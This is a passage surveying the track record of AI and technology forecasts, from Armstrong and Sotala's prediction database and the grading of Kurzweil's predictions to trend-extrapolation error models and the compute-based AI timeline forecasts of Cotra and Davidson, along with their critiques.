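Hutter also asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. In a world where the only activity is noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and faster computers cannot produce a better player. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no practical computer could find it by searching every game to the end, so programs can only get closer to it. If perfect play counts as 1 and a program's skill is I, then 1/(1 − I) rises to infinity as the program approaches perfection, but Hutter did not think this would be an intelligence explosion in any real sense. He doubted that people are already near a general upper limit, but could not rule it out. If they are, outsiders with good enough recordings would still understand what the insiders were doing.

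Hutter's insiders would notice no change only if everything around them sped up as much as they did, and a chip factory in the physical world would not. He expected the insiders to design their own computers and real machines in factories to build them. If fabrication and testing took nine months, insiders thinking a thousand times faster than people would wait 750 subjective years for each new generation of chips. Outsiders measuring computing power in calendar time would see it growing at twice its old rate, while insiders measuring it in subjective years would think that progress had almost stopped.

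## Studies of how long-range forecasts turned out, 2012 to 2022

Forecasts that extend a trend at the old pace are easier to check than the arguments about fast machine researchers, which nobody can test until such researchers exist. People have published dates for AI since 1950, and some of those dates have passed. From 2012 onward, several people checked how old predictions had turned out, and others tested trend extrapolation on dozens of technologies, most of them unrelated to computing.

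### Dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, compiled it by searching the literature. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Experts in relevant fields made 62 of those, and journalists, writers and other amateurs made 33.

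To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for a partial form of AI, he used that date without adjusting it. "Within thirty years" can mean a range, whose midpoint is 15 years away, or a deadline 30 years away, so he had to judge from the text which one the forecaster meant.

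Experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and Armstrong and Sotala could see no difference between the experts' dates and the amateurs'. They then tested two popular sayings about AI forecasts.

One saying is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them while they are still in the same job. Experts placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of 62 predictions (34%), and amateurs did so in 13 of 33 (39%).

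The other saying, the Maes-Garreau law, is that forecasters expect AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) placed AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death.

Any ten-year window will contain some predictions by chance. If dates fell evenly across 45 years, a ten-year window would contain 22% of them, so the figures give no support to the Maes-Garreau law. For a window to contain 34%, evenly spread dates would have to span only about 30 years. This suggests some clustering around the twenty-year mark, though Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' figure weak evidence.

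Armstrong and Sotala were more troubled by 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them made before the AI winter, the funding slump of the 1980s and 1990s. They thought it likely that newer forecasters were repeating the same mistakes, because the failed predictions had placed AI about as many years ahead as the later ones did. The comparison is a little unfair, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes recent predictions with distant dates.

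The study also measured agreement more than accuracy. Experts who contradict one another can't all be right, but one of them may be, and in 2012 most of the predicted dates had not yet passed. A forecast made in 2010 that AI was twenty years away gives a date of 2030. If human-level AI arrives around then, the people who made such forecasts will look well informed, even if they chose twenty years for the same poor reasons as forecasters in the 1960s.

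Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for why expertise might not help. Studies of expert judgement find that people become good at predictions when they make similar ones repeatedly and quickly learn the results. Someone forecasting AI predicts a single event and may wait decades to learn whether the prediction was right. In a 2014 follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 book, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

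Reducing a forecast to a single year also loses some of what the forecaster meant. In *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace (2015) returned to the same data for AI Impacts and plotted two kinds of date: roughly, the year before which a forecaster thought AI unlikely and the year after which the forecaster thought it likely.

### Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' scores

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to grade than most because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes everyday life in 2009 and 2019 in great detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another count, in which he found 108 predictions in the same book and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

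For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong wanted people other than Kurzweil to score Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, producing 531 assessments. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, so nobody could choose the easy ones. A second group, on a volunteering website called Youtopia, made 204 assessments and could choose which statements to mark.

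Armstrong printed his instructions to the volunteers in a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*. He gave Kurzweil two extra years, until the end of 2011, and told the volunteers to give full credit for obvious predictions but no benefit of the doubt for ambiguous ones. A prediction counted only if someone who read it in 1999 could have understood it and used it to their advantage.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019. This time he had 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments.

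| Who marked them | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

The volunteers' rows give shares of assessments, since several people marked the same statement.

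Disagreement about timing explains little of the gap. Kurzweil counted a prediction as essentially correct if it was only a few years from coming true, but he put just 12 of his 147 predictions in this group. If he hadn't counted those as correct, he would still have scored 78%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about predictions he considered entirely correct.

Whether many of Kurzweil's predictions count as true depends on how one reads a single word. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". In 2010 he counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets, wore iPod nanos as pins and had computers in their hearing aids. To support his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. He defended his prediction of displays that project images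 onto the eye on the grounds that such displays existed and he had never said they would be widespread.

None of these readings is absurd, but few people in 1999 would have expected the clothing prediction to mean a phone in a pocket. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil called anything on sale "common", regardless of its price or how few people owned it. Another pointed out that the volunteers may not have heard of the newest products, and that Kurzweil may have overestimated how widespread new products were.

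The score also depends on how a grader divides up the text. If four statements all depend on one technology that never arrived, they can count as one failure or as four. Splitting can also help a forecaster. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit because local roads were still mostly conventional.

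The volunteers' scores are a better guide for people who want to use a forecast, because users have to act on what the words seem to mean at the time. The scores are still rough: the two groups that marked the 2009 predictions had almost the same instructions, but the shares of statements they judged true differed by 12 percentage points.

Virtual reality accounted for much of the 2019 list's poor result. The volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, and all five concerned three-dimensional phone calls or convincing artificial touch. The list's 105 statements are therefore far from independent of one another. Two other false statements became true within months of the deadline, when the pandemic moved most teaching and most meetings online. The technology had been ready for years, so in those two cases Kurzweil had misjudged how many people would want to use it.

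Some readers wondered whether Kurzweil's predictions were simply early. In 2020 one of them gave a 15% chance that everything takes ten years longer than he expected, in which case most of the 2019 list should be true by 2029. The same reader gave a 25% chance that everything takes twice as long, in which case most of the list should be true by 2039.

Another reader thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware. Carbon nanotube chips had not arrived by 2020, but speech recognition and usable machine translation had, mostly within the previous few years. This reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extrapolating from the performance of existing translation and speech programs. This counts in Kurzweil's favour, because he expected growing computing power to make better methods possible without knowing what they would be.

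It is hard to judge a forecaster from any of these scores, because nobody knows what an ordinary forecaster would have scored. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But there is no agreed way to calculate the score expected by chance for such varied predictions, and a forecaster can raise their score by adding obvious ones.

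### Remembered forecasts and forgotten ones

Kurzweil complained that his critics picked out his failures. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, but left out more than a hundred that Kurzweil considered correct. Selection can also favour a forecaster, because people keep quoting a prediction that came true long after they have forgotten the others. A fair study has to collect forecasts by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out.

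In several retrospective studies, the technology analyst Carie Mullins and her colleagues gathered technology forecasts from published documents, checked whether and when the predicted events had happened, and compared the forecasting methods. Quantitative forecasts, such as those that extend a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Part of the quantitative advantage may come from the choice of question, since people extrapolate quantities with years of measurements and use expert judgement for questions that lack such a record.

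In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that past forecasting exercises provide little evidence for or against the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more. The forecasts were often too vague to score, and forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. In most cases he also had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so he could not tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make.

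Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a more encouraging conclusion in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had asked the consultancy Arb Research to collect and score the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made outside their fiction. They were the three most celebrated science fiction writers of their generation, and selecting them on that basis avoided selecting for accuracy. Karnofsky considered Asimov's record quite good and Heinlein's poor, and saw no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless.

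Later that year the software engineer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found that most were wrong. He also thought the scoring behind Karnofsky's essay was too lenient. In his view, the people with better records knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the famous futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything.

As with Kurzweil's predictions, part of the disagreement is about how to score vague statements. Karnofsky and Luu also had different standards. Karnofsky's argument requires only that predictions made decades ahead contain some information, while Luu was looking for methods good enough to rely on. A forecaster who is right about surprising developments a third of the time could meet Karnofsky's standard but not Luu's.

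### Moore's law and Wright's law

Testing trend extrapolation on numbers can avoid vague wording. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records covering 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with the costs that followed.

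They compared six formulas. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = B × exp(−r × t)

Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. It states that cost falls by the same percentage every time total production to date doubles:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time in years, x is the number of units ever made, and B, r and w are constants fitted to the data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A more complicated formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast poorly, so the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

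The two laws perform alike because production of almost every technology also grew exponentially. If production grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with r = w × g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate and that the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

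This similarity matters for the time-scale objection because the two laws differ on what drives progress. In Moore's law, cost depends only on time. In Wright's law, it depends on production, which is a rough measure of effort and experience. Suppose that production doubles every two years and cost halves every four. If production began to double every year, Wright's law would predict that cost would halve every two years, while Moore's law would still predict every four. Past data can't show clearly which law is right, because the growth rate of production rarely changed. The good record of Moore's law is therefore not evidence that progress would continue at the same rate if research and production sped up.

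### How the error grows with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecaster should expect to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size is σ:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

When forecasters fit a trend in the usual way, they assume that the cost will return to the trend line after a bad year. In a random walk, the cost may never return to the line, because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, including the effect of any shock.

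A forecaster with m years of past changes estimates the drift by averaging them, and then extends it τ years ahead. This produces two kinds of error. The future shocks add up, and since each has variance σ², the total after τ years has variance σ²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance σ²/m. The forecaster applies it τ times, which multiplies that variance by τ². Adding the two gives

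error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The shocks matter more in short forecasts. The two terms are equal when τ = m, and beyond that the error in the drift is larger. Reducing the error in the drift requires a longer record. More data points within the same period do not help, because the average yearly change depends only on the first and last costs.

Suppose σ is 0.2, meaning a typical shock moves the cost by about 20%, and someone uses 25 years of data to forecast 25 years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is 0.04 × (25 + 25) = 2, so one standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, on the logarithmic scale. Since exp(1.41) is about 4, about two forecasts in three should fall within a factor of 4 of the true value. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so at 18 months per doubling, an error of that size would put the forecast date off by about 3 years.

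Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. They concluded that shocks are not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. With the best-fitting correlation, the factor of 4 in the example becomes about 7.

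| Years ahead (25 years of data, σ = 0.2) | Typical error, independent shocks | Error in the date | Typical error, correlated shocks | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | 1.1 years | factor of 1.9 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | factor of 2.1 | 1.6 years | factor of 2.7 | 2.2 years |
| 25 | factor of 4.1 | 3.1 years | factor of 6.8 | 4.2 years |
| 50 | factor of 12 | 5.3 years | factor of 28 | 7.2 years |

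Computer hardware costs are more erratic than this example assumes. Farmer and Lafond give σ as 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for memory chips. But these costs also fall very fast, which limits the error in forecast dates. Dividing the typical error in cost by the yearly fall in cost gives the error in years. Over 25 years, with independent shocks, this is about 3.4 years for transistors, 3.9 for hard disks and 6 for memory chips. Solar panels have smaller shocks, with σ at 0.15, but their cost has fallen by only about 10% a year, so the same calculation gives an error of more than 10 years.

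These results probably make the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly improved. They judged this from the complete records, which past forecasters would not have had. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which rose in cost. For several decades, experts in the United States underestimated that cost by roughly a factor of three. The remaining technologies also improved slightly more slowly than forecast at the longest ranges, though fewer data were available there.

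*Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review of trend extrapolation methods, describes a forecast that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within its predicted range, although four years is a short test. The review also covers a 2021 comparison of expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Even so, extrapolated costs do not seem to err in one direction as a general rule.

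The amount of computing that Kurzweil forecast $1,000 would buy in 2019 was still about 200 times what it bought in 2025. By the formula, with σ at 0.2 and 25 years of data, an error that large over 20 years is more than three standard deviations, even with correlated shocks. But the formula applies to forecasts that assume a constant growth rate, and Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. His error is therefore a reason to be wary of assuming that a growth rate will keep rising.

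Production is harder to forecast than cost. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar power and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They had no error estimate for this forecast, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. In 2024 solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of the world's energy. Training compute is hard to forecast for the same reason, because it depends partly on how many chips developers will buy.

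### From cost to capability

Cost trends are far more predictable than the step from computing to capability. For a 25-year forecast of computer hardware, the random-walk model gives a typical error of a few years. The gap between Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's computing power equals 15 years of hardware progress if computing power doubles every 18 months, and it doesn't include any uncertainty about software. Turing's forecast shows the difference in predictability most clearly, since the storage he predicted arrived early and the program arrived about 25 years late.

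Armstrong and Sotala explained the difference by separating "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from a great deal of work and money. It is fairly predictable because the efforts of many engineers average out, and Moore's law may be the best example. Insight means an idea nobody has had yet. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem, even though they know exactly what a proof would have to establish. AI researchers do not even know which insights they lack, if any.

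Forecasters who argue that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed assume that the whole problem is grind, or work that requires no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala objected that these forecasters often fail to justify that assumption. The objection is fair, although the division between grind and insight is less sharp than it sounds. More computing power may make insights more likely, even if it doesn't determine when they come. Cheaper computing lets researchers try more ideas, as Moravec told Hanson, and the speech and translation programs that Kurzweil expected did appear once computers were fast enough for better methods.

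Forecasters also can't measure the error in this step the way Farmer and Lafond measured the error in cost forecasts. Farmer and Lafond could pool thousands of forecasts because people record costs every year. A forecaster who assumes that human-level AI will arrive a certain number of years after the hardware has no earlier arrivals from which to estimate the delay, and so has no σ to put in the formula.

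Armstrong and Sotala proposed testing a trend by imagining that history had gone differently in some respect the trend ignores, and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law did well on this test, and seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. But people still did the research in these imagined histories, as they did for all 53 technologies in the cost hindcasts, so neither test answers the time-scale objection.

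## Forecasts from the computing used to train AI, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2022, research on neural networks, which learn by adjusting large numbers of parameters, gave forecasters some of the evidence they had lacked about how computing affects what an AI program can do. It also led many of them to extend the trend in training compute instead of the trend in chip prices.

### From chip prices to training compute

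In *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis for OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is growth of about 11.5-fold a year. If chip price-performance doubles every two years, it grows only about 1.4-fold a year, so a forecast based on it alone would have missed most of the growth. Developers must have gained the remaining factor of eight by buying more chips and using them for longer.

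Growth at that rate could not last long, because spending would have had to keep rising about as fast. Epoch AI later found that OpenAI had overestimated the rate, and that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published its estimate. In 2022, Epoch AI wrote that training compute had grown about 10 billion-fold since 2010, or nearly sevenfold a year. Sarma and colleagues put the growth at four- to sixfold a year. Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) uses Epoch AI figures that come to 3.6-fold a year, a doubling about every six and a half months. These estimates cover different periods and different sets of models, so the differences between them don't prove that growth slowed.

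Researchers also had a historical reason to think that computing mattered. Many of the methods that succeeded after 2012 were decades old, and became competitive only when people could run them on much more powerful machines.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and its training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential ones for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. If neither size nor data held the model back, loss fell as a power of training compute:

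loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.05

Ten times the compute reduces loss by about 11% (a factor of 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89). Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

The training compute of a standard language model is easy to estimate, because each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token of training text:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

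For LLaMa-3.1-405B, which trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives the same total that Meta reported, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Developers can also get better models from the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that most large models were too big for the amount of text they trained on. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used about the same compute on less than a quarter as much text. Forecasters combine algorithmic progress with the computing trend by calculating effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁵.

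A scaling law can predict a model's loss before it is trained. But nobody knows what loss a model would need to do a scientist's job, so forecasters still had no threshold. The best-known forecast of this period took its thresholds from the brain, as Moravec had done with the retina.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote that forecast at the foundation Open Philanthropy and released it in September 2020. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much. She called a model transformative if its copies, once running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

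Epoch AI published a guide to the six estimates, or anchors, that Cotra used for the first step. Two are based on computation that has already happened in nature.

The lifetime anchor counts the operations one brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10⁹ seconds. At Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total is 10²³, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 did not transform the world, so a figure that low is wrong or incomplete. Cotra's own inputs gave about 10²⁷ operations. She raised the median to 10²⁸ because machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and because the lower figure gave too high a chance that a model no bigger than those that already existed would be transformative.

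The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons appeared, treating evolution as a search that produced the human brain. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ operations. If neurons have existed for 600 million years, that is about 5,000 operations per second for each animal.

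The three neural network anchors estimate what it would cost to train a network comparable to the brain. They use subjective seconds, and for Cotra one of these is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

training compute = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra based the first quantity on the brain and multiplied it by about ten to allow for less efficient design. She then estimated how many parameters a network of that size would have and used scaling laws to calculate the number of examples.

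The remaining quantity, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It might be a second or so for predicting the next word in a sentence, and months for running a company or a research project. Cotra let the horizon range from one to 10⁹ subjective seconds and divided that range into three bands, each covering a factor of a thousand. Moving up a band multiplies the training compute by about 300.

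The genome anchor also uses the brain's operations per second, but sets the model's parameter count to only the number of bytes in the human genome. It assumes a long horizon, because evolution gets feedback on a genome only after the animal has lived with it.

| Anchor | Median training compute, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
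| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude. Cotra considered the effective horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

### What developers could afford

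For the second step, Cotra extended trends in algorithms, prices and spending. She assumed that:

- algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years
- the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold
- spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

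Multiplied together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. The combined model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI by very early dates, because it left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance by late dates, because researchers would probably find other routes by then.

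In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI earlier, to 2040. She had previously put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at about 15%. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) reported that the superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in a 2022 tournament differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency, which were all inputs to her forecast.

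### Davidson's model

In Cotra's model, people make all the progress in algorithms and chips. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's distribution for the training compute required but let AI contribute to that progress. He announced his draft report in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023).

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines effective compute as the product of three quantities:

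effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the largest run

Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending, so its exponential growth rate is the sum of theirs. If software efficiency and spending both double in a year and operations per dollar rise by half, effective compute grows sixfold.

He measured capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in software and hardware research, which speeds up that research. The tasks AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the rest, much as serial steps limit speedup in Amdahl's law. Research also gets harder as it advances. In the online version of the model, each doubling of research input yields 1.25 doublings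 of software efficiency. In the notation used earlier for chips, *a* is 0.8, much closer to 1 than the 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for Moore's law. Because *a* is below 1, progress still accelerates once AI does the research, but much less sharply than in the 36-month series.

Davidson mainly wanted to know how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. His best guess was that this takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The role of AI in research makes a large difference to the answer:

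| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, people do all the research | 8 years |
| Full model, people do all the research | about 12 years |
| Full model, AI takes over research tasks | about 5 years |
| Median when the inputs vary | about 3 years |

The full model without AI research gives a longer time than the simple calculation because it includes more bottlenecks. When Davidson varied the inputs, a tenth of the simulations gave less than 0.8 years and a tenth gave more than 12.5.

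Davidson's median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's method. Faster research explains only part of the difference. Davidson also assumed that developers could spend more on the largest training run and could make up for a weaker model by giving it much more computing when it runs.

This applies the time-scale objection to a practical forecast, and it moves the date by at most ten years. The change is small because people still do most of the research until AI is close to full automation. After that, the model departs sharply from the old trend. Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, because automation would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. The model's later stages are probably too fast, because it doesn't treat data as a separate input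 or include the delay between developing a system and using it.

### Whether brains are a useful measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that brains and computers use computing so differently that the amount a brain needs is no guide to the amount a computer needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive when a computer uses 20 watts. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one first, making any estimate based on existing methods obsolete. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this to flight, since nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 but it was routine by 1920.

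Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation that employed Cotra, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique concerned assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra had not claimed that AI would be built like a brain, or that it would arrive exactly when the compute became affordable. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky relied on a weaker conclusion, that even some of the most extreme anchors would probably become affordable within the century. This is a fair defence of the report as a rough upper bound, but it gives less support to the median of 2052, the number most people quoted.

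Commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued more directly about whether computing drives progress. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had contributed many of the ideas in Davidson's model, argued that computing had grown by many factors of ten and the number of researchers by only a few, so most of the change came from computing. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, replied that even a constant number of researchers keeps finding better algorithms, so holding their number constant does not hold algorithms constant. She asked whether any amount of computing could make a chatbot like ELIZA match GPT-3.

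Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm benefits from extra computing only up to a point, but that new algorithms keep appearing that can use more. Performance therefore keeps rising with computing, even though no single algorithm could sustain the rise. Kosoy found it suspicious that the same smooth relationship should hold across very different algorithms. Her doubt is reasonable, because Cotra's anchors state the computing required in terms of 2020 methods. If those methods stop improving well short of human ability, no amount of computing will get them there.

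Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed to measurements from chess. The program Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Modern software would have let a competitor win that tournament with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware running the old software would have cut the cost by a factor of well over a thousand. By this comparison, hardware mattered much more for reaching the 1995 standard, but software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could not reach it on any practical machine. The value of an algorithm in units of compute therefore depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison, which is a problem for the whole idea of effective compute.

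### A few inputs and too little doubt

The blogger nostalgebraist had a different complaint. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought the report's many pages of modelling were built around a simple assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Given enough decades of cheaper computing, someone could afford any threshold, even one based on all of evolution. Alexander replied that a forecast has to assume many background conditions, and that the model was still useful for calculating when the threshold would come within reach.

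Nostalgebraist also pointed out, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested mainly on one paper about image recognition. Cotra had disclosed this herself, and said she had spent the least time on that part of the model. Algorithmic progress later turned out to matter more than Moore's law.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for important inputs, including how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. Cotra had allowed for wide uncertainty about the threshold but very little about the growth rate. Yet a trillionfold increase takes 30 years at 2.5-fold growth a year and 12 years at tenfold growth. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

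David Roodman reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020. His main criticism, as quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach, which used a broad range of anchors. Averaging works when several methods estimate the same quantity with independent errors. Cotra's anchors are rival theories of what the quantity is, so if one is right, the others are wrong. Weighting them describes her uncertainty honestly but doesn't bring the average closer to the truth.

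### The forecast after five years

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander applied the comparison to both models in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. On Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold, made up of a 3.6-fold increase in physical compute and a roughly threefold gain from better algorithms. (The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence.)

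The models used an algorithmic gain of only about 30% a year. That leaves about a 2.8-fold increase in physical compute, not far below Epoch AI's figure. Part of the difference is that the models did not account for training runs getting longer. Alexander was impressed that they had roughly predicted the enormous growth in spending on data centres.

Suppose the threshold is twelve factors of ten above the computing used to train GPT-3, or about 10³⁵ operations. The number of years from GPT-3 to the threshold is then 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

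| Inputs | Yearly growth | Wait | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the models assumed | 3.6-fold | 21.6 years | 2042 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 years | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 years | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress therefore accounts for most of the change. Cotra had started from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained successful image-recognition models and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less, a halving every 16 months, or a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers couldn't test their methods on a transformative model as they could on an image benchmark. This adjustment caused about a third of the error in this input, and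 the rest came from the measurement itself. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become easy, with few improvements left to find, while frontier methods still had plenty of room to improve.

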